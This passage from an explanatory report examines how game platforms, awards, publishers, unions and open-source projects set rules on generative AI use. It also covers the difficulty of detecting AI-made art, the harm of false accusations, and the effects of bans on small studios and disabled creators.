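The researchers also read 600 reviews that mentioned AI, choosing mostly negative ones. The main complaint was that AI material looked careless. Other reviewers enjoyed a game but refused to recommend it on principle, and one felt "morally wrong" for playing it. These reviewers wrote about artists losing work, stolen training data and a flood of cheap games, and a few mentioned the environment. The researchers had trouble classifying the phrase "AI slop", which can mean either that the art is bad or that using AI is wrong. A small group complained instead that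 developers had not used AI to fix poor translations.

Some players also checked whether the disclosures were true by comparing developers' statements with the pictures in their games or looking up old versions of the games' web pages. One player saw characters with three fingers and did not believe that AI had supplied only "reference and inspiration".

### Awards, companies and open-source projects

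The Indie Game Awards applied a stricter standard than Steam. In December 2025 the organisers gave two prizes, including Game of the Year, to *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, by the French studio Sandfall Interactive, and withdrew both within days. Sandfall had told them that it had not used generative AI, then confirmed that it had. The studio explained that some AI-generated placeholder textures had stayed in the released game by mistake, and it had soon replaced them. The corrected game would have had no AI textures to declare under Steam's narrowed rule, but the organisers judged how the studio had made it.

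Companies can also keep generative AI out of their products. In August 2024 the maker of Procreate, a drawing app for the iPad, promised to do this and called the technology "built on a foundation of theft". Artists who are tired of turning off new AI features in Photoshop won't have to do so in Procreate. But this is one company's promise, and customers would have no obvious remedy if its owners changed their minds.

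Publishers that ban AI depend on the people who supply the work to comply, and may not know whether they have. The magazine *Clarkesworld* refuses stories written or developed with AI. Wizards of the Coast, which publishes *Dungeons & Dragons* and the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, told its artists in 2023 not to use AI in finished work. In January 2024 the company insisted that people had made a promotional picture for *Magic*, then admitted that AI components had got into it through ordinary design software.

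Several open-source projects, whose programmers share their code publicly, reject AI-written contributions. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned them in April 2024 because the project feared breaching copyright, doubted the code's quality, and objected to the conduct of AI companies, including their energy and water use and the harm to workers. NetBSD, another operating system, decided that year to presume AI-generated code "tainted" unless its core developers had approved it in writing. QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, began rejecting AI-generated code in 2025. Its contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and the project did not think they could do so for AI output while the law was unsettled.

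Better coding tools have since weakened the doubts about quality, and court rulings could remove the legal concerns, but Gentoo's ethical objections would remain. Fedora, another version of Linux, decided in 2025 to accept AI-assisted code if contributors take responsibility for it and disclose substantial use.

### Which objections become rules

| Rule | Consent | Credit | Pay | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
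| Writers' 2026 contract | No, only notice of training licences | Yes | Yes | Yes, to the writer |
| Actors' 2026 film and television contract | Yes, for many uses of replicas | Not covered | Yes, for replicas | Synthetics, to the union |
| ArtStation, September 2026 | Training forbidden by default | No | No | AI products in its marketplace |
| Steam | No | No | No | Yes, to customers |
| Comic-Con's old art show rule | No | Yes, for a named style | Sales forbidden | Yes, to visitors |

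Demands for consent, credit, pay and disclosure become rules because each concerns a specific act by a specific party. An arbitrator can decide whether a studio paid an actor for using her digital replica and award her money if it did not. Unions also had decades of experience in enforcing credit and pay. Consent is harder to secure from a party that has not signed a contract. Actors can therefore veto many uses of their replicas, while illustrators rely on opt-out tags that crawlers can ignore.

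None of the rules in the table limits energy use. American unions can legally require employers to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but not over how an AI supplier generates its electricity. A website or convention could set an energy limit, but companies haven't published energy measurements for many of the tools it would have to judge. Gentoo gave environmental harm as one reason for its ban, but the ban covers every tool, including the most efficient ones.

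Distrust of a company is also hard to turn into a rule, because it concerns the company's character rather than any one act. A union could ask a studio to avoid a particular supplier, but it would have to renegotiate whenever the market changed. Blanket bans avoid this problem by covering all suppliers. Customers who distrust one company usually have to leave individually.

### Detection and false accusations

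Most of these rules rely on people admitting that they used AI. The Indie Game Awards acted on the studio's confirmation, and Steam relies on developers' statements. People cannot reliably detect AI use by eye. In an earlier experiment by Bazzaz and Cooper, players did barely better than chance at guessing whether a person or AI had made short game levels.

Honest artists are most at risk of false accusation when most work is human. Suppose a convention receives 1,000 pictures, 100 of them AI-made, and a judge is right 60% of the time about both kinds. That was the median score in the online picture test that Chen and colleagues analysed. The judge would catch 60 AI pictures and wrongly accuse the makers of 360 human ones, so six out of seven accusations would be false. A judge who is right 95% of the time would catch 95 AI pictures and wrongly accuse the makers of 45 human ones, so about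 a third of the accusations would still be false.

False accusations of AI use can do serious harm. In December 2022 moderators of a large art forum on Reddit banned the illustrator Ben Moran after mistaking a hand-painted book cover for AI work. Moran offered to show the working files, and a moderator replied that a serious artist should find a different style. After *Clair Obscur* lost its Game of the Year prize over AI use, the prize went to *Blue Prince*, whose publisher then had to deny a report that this game had used AI too. Artists whose natural style resembles popular AI pictures face the greatest risk, and in many cases the resemblance may exist because the models were trained on work like theirs.

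Organisers can reduce the risk of punishing someone wrongly by first asking for layered files, sketches or recordings. This protects people who kept such records, but it adds unpaid work. Recordings are also no longer conclusive, because since 2024 software such as Paints-Undo has been able to generate a plausible video of a finished picture being made.

Weak detection also rewards dishonesty. Bazzaz and Cooper cite experiments in which people lost more trust when someone else exposed their use of AI than when they disclosed it themselves. But if exposure costs a freelancer three times as much as disclosure, hiding AI use loses less money on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one in three.

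### Small studios and disabled creators

Bans could most hurt people with the least money. A large publisher can hire an illustrator, a translator and voice actors, while a solo developer may have to use AI or go without. Paid games on Steam that disclosed AI cost $10.23 on average, against $14.70 for procedural games, which suggests that smaller productions use AI more. A ban could prevent some of those games from being made.

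Artists can reply that illustrators at the start of their careers depend on cheap commissions from small studios, so exempting those studios would expose the people least able to absorb the loss. The Steam reviews also suggest that some players don't demand polish, since many of those who objected on principle said they would accept rougher human-made art. That doesn't help a developer who can't draw and has no money, but it makes simple graphics a more realistic choice.

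The argument about disability became a public dispute in September 2024. National Novel Writing Month, an American organisation that encouraged people to draft a novel in a month, said that condemning AI outright had "classist and ableist undertones". It argued that some people need help with writing, while others can write unaided or pay for help. Many writers, including disabled ones, objected to being used to defend the technology, and some left the organisation's advisory boards. Few of the queer and disabled fiction writers surveyed by Lamb and colleagues had ever used generative AI, although the sample was drawn from one writer's networks and can't represent everyone with a disability.

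Even if most disabled writers reject AI, a ban can be unfair to the few who need it. A programmer who can't type for long because of an injury might dictate instructions to a coding agent, and Gentoo's rule would exclude the code however carefully the programmer checked it. Rules can allow for this by separating help with access, such as transcription or spelling, from generating the work. The writers' contract allows such help, since it lets a writer use AI with the company's agreement. An open-source project or a convention could offer a similar exception on request. It would then have to decide who qualifies, and some people would have to disclose a disability to strangers to take part.
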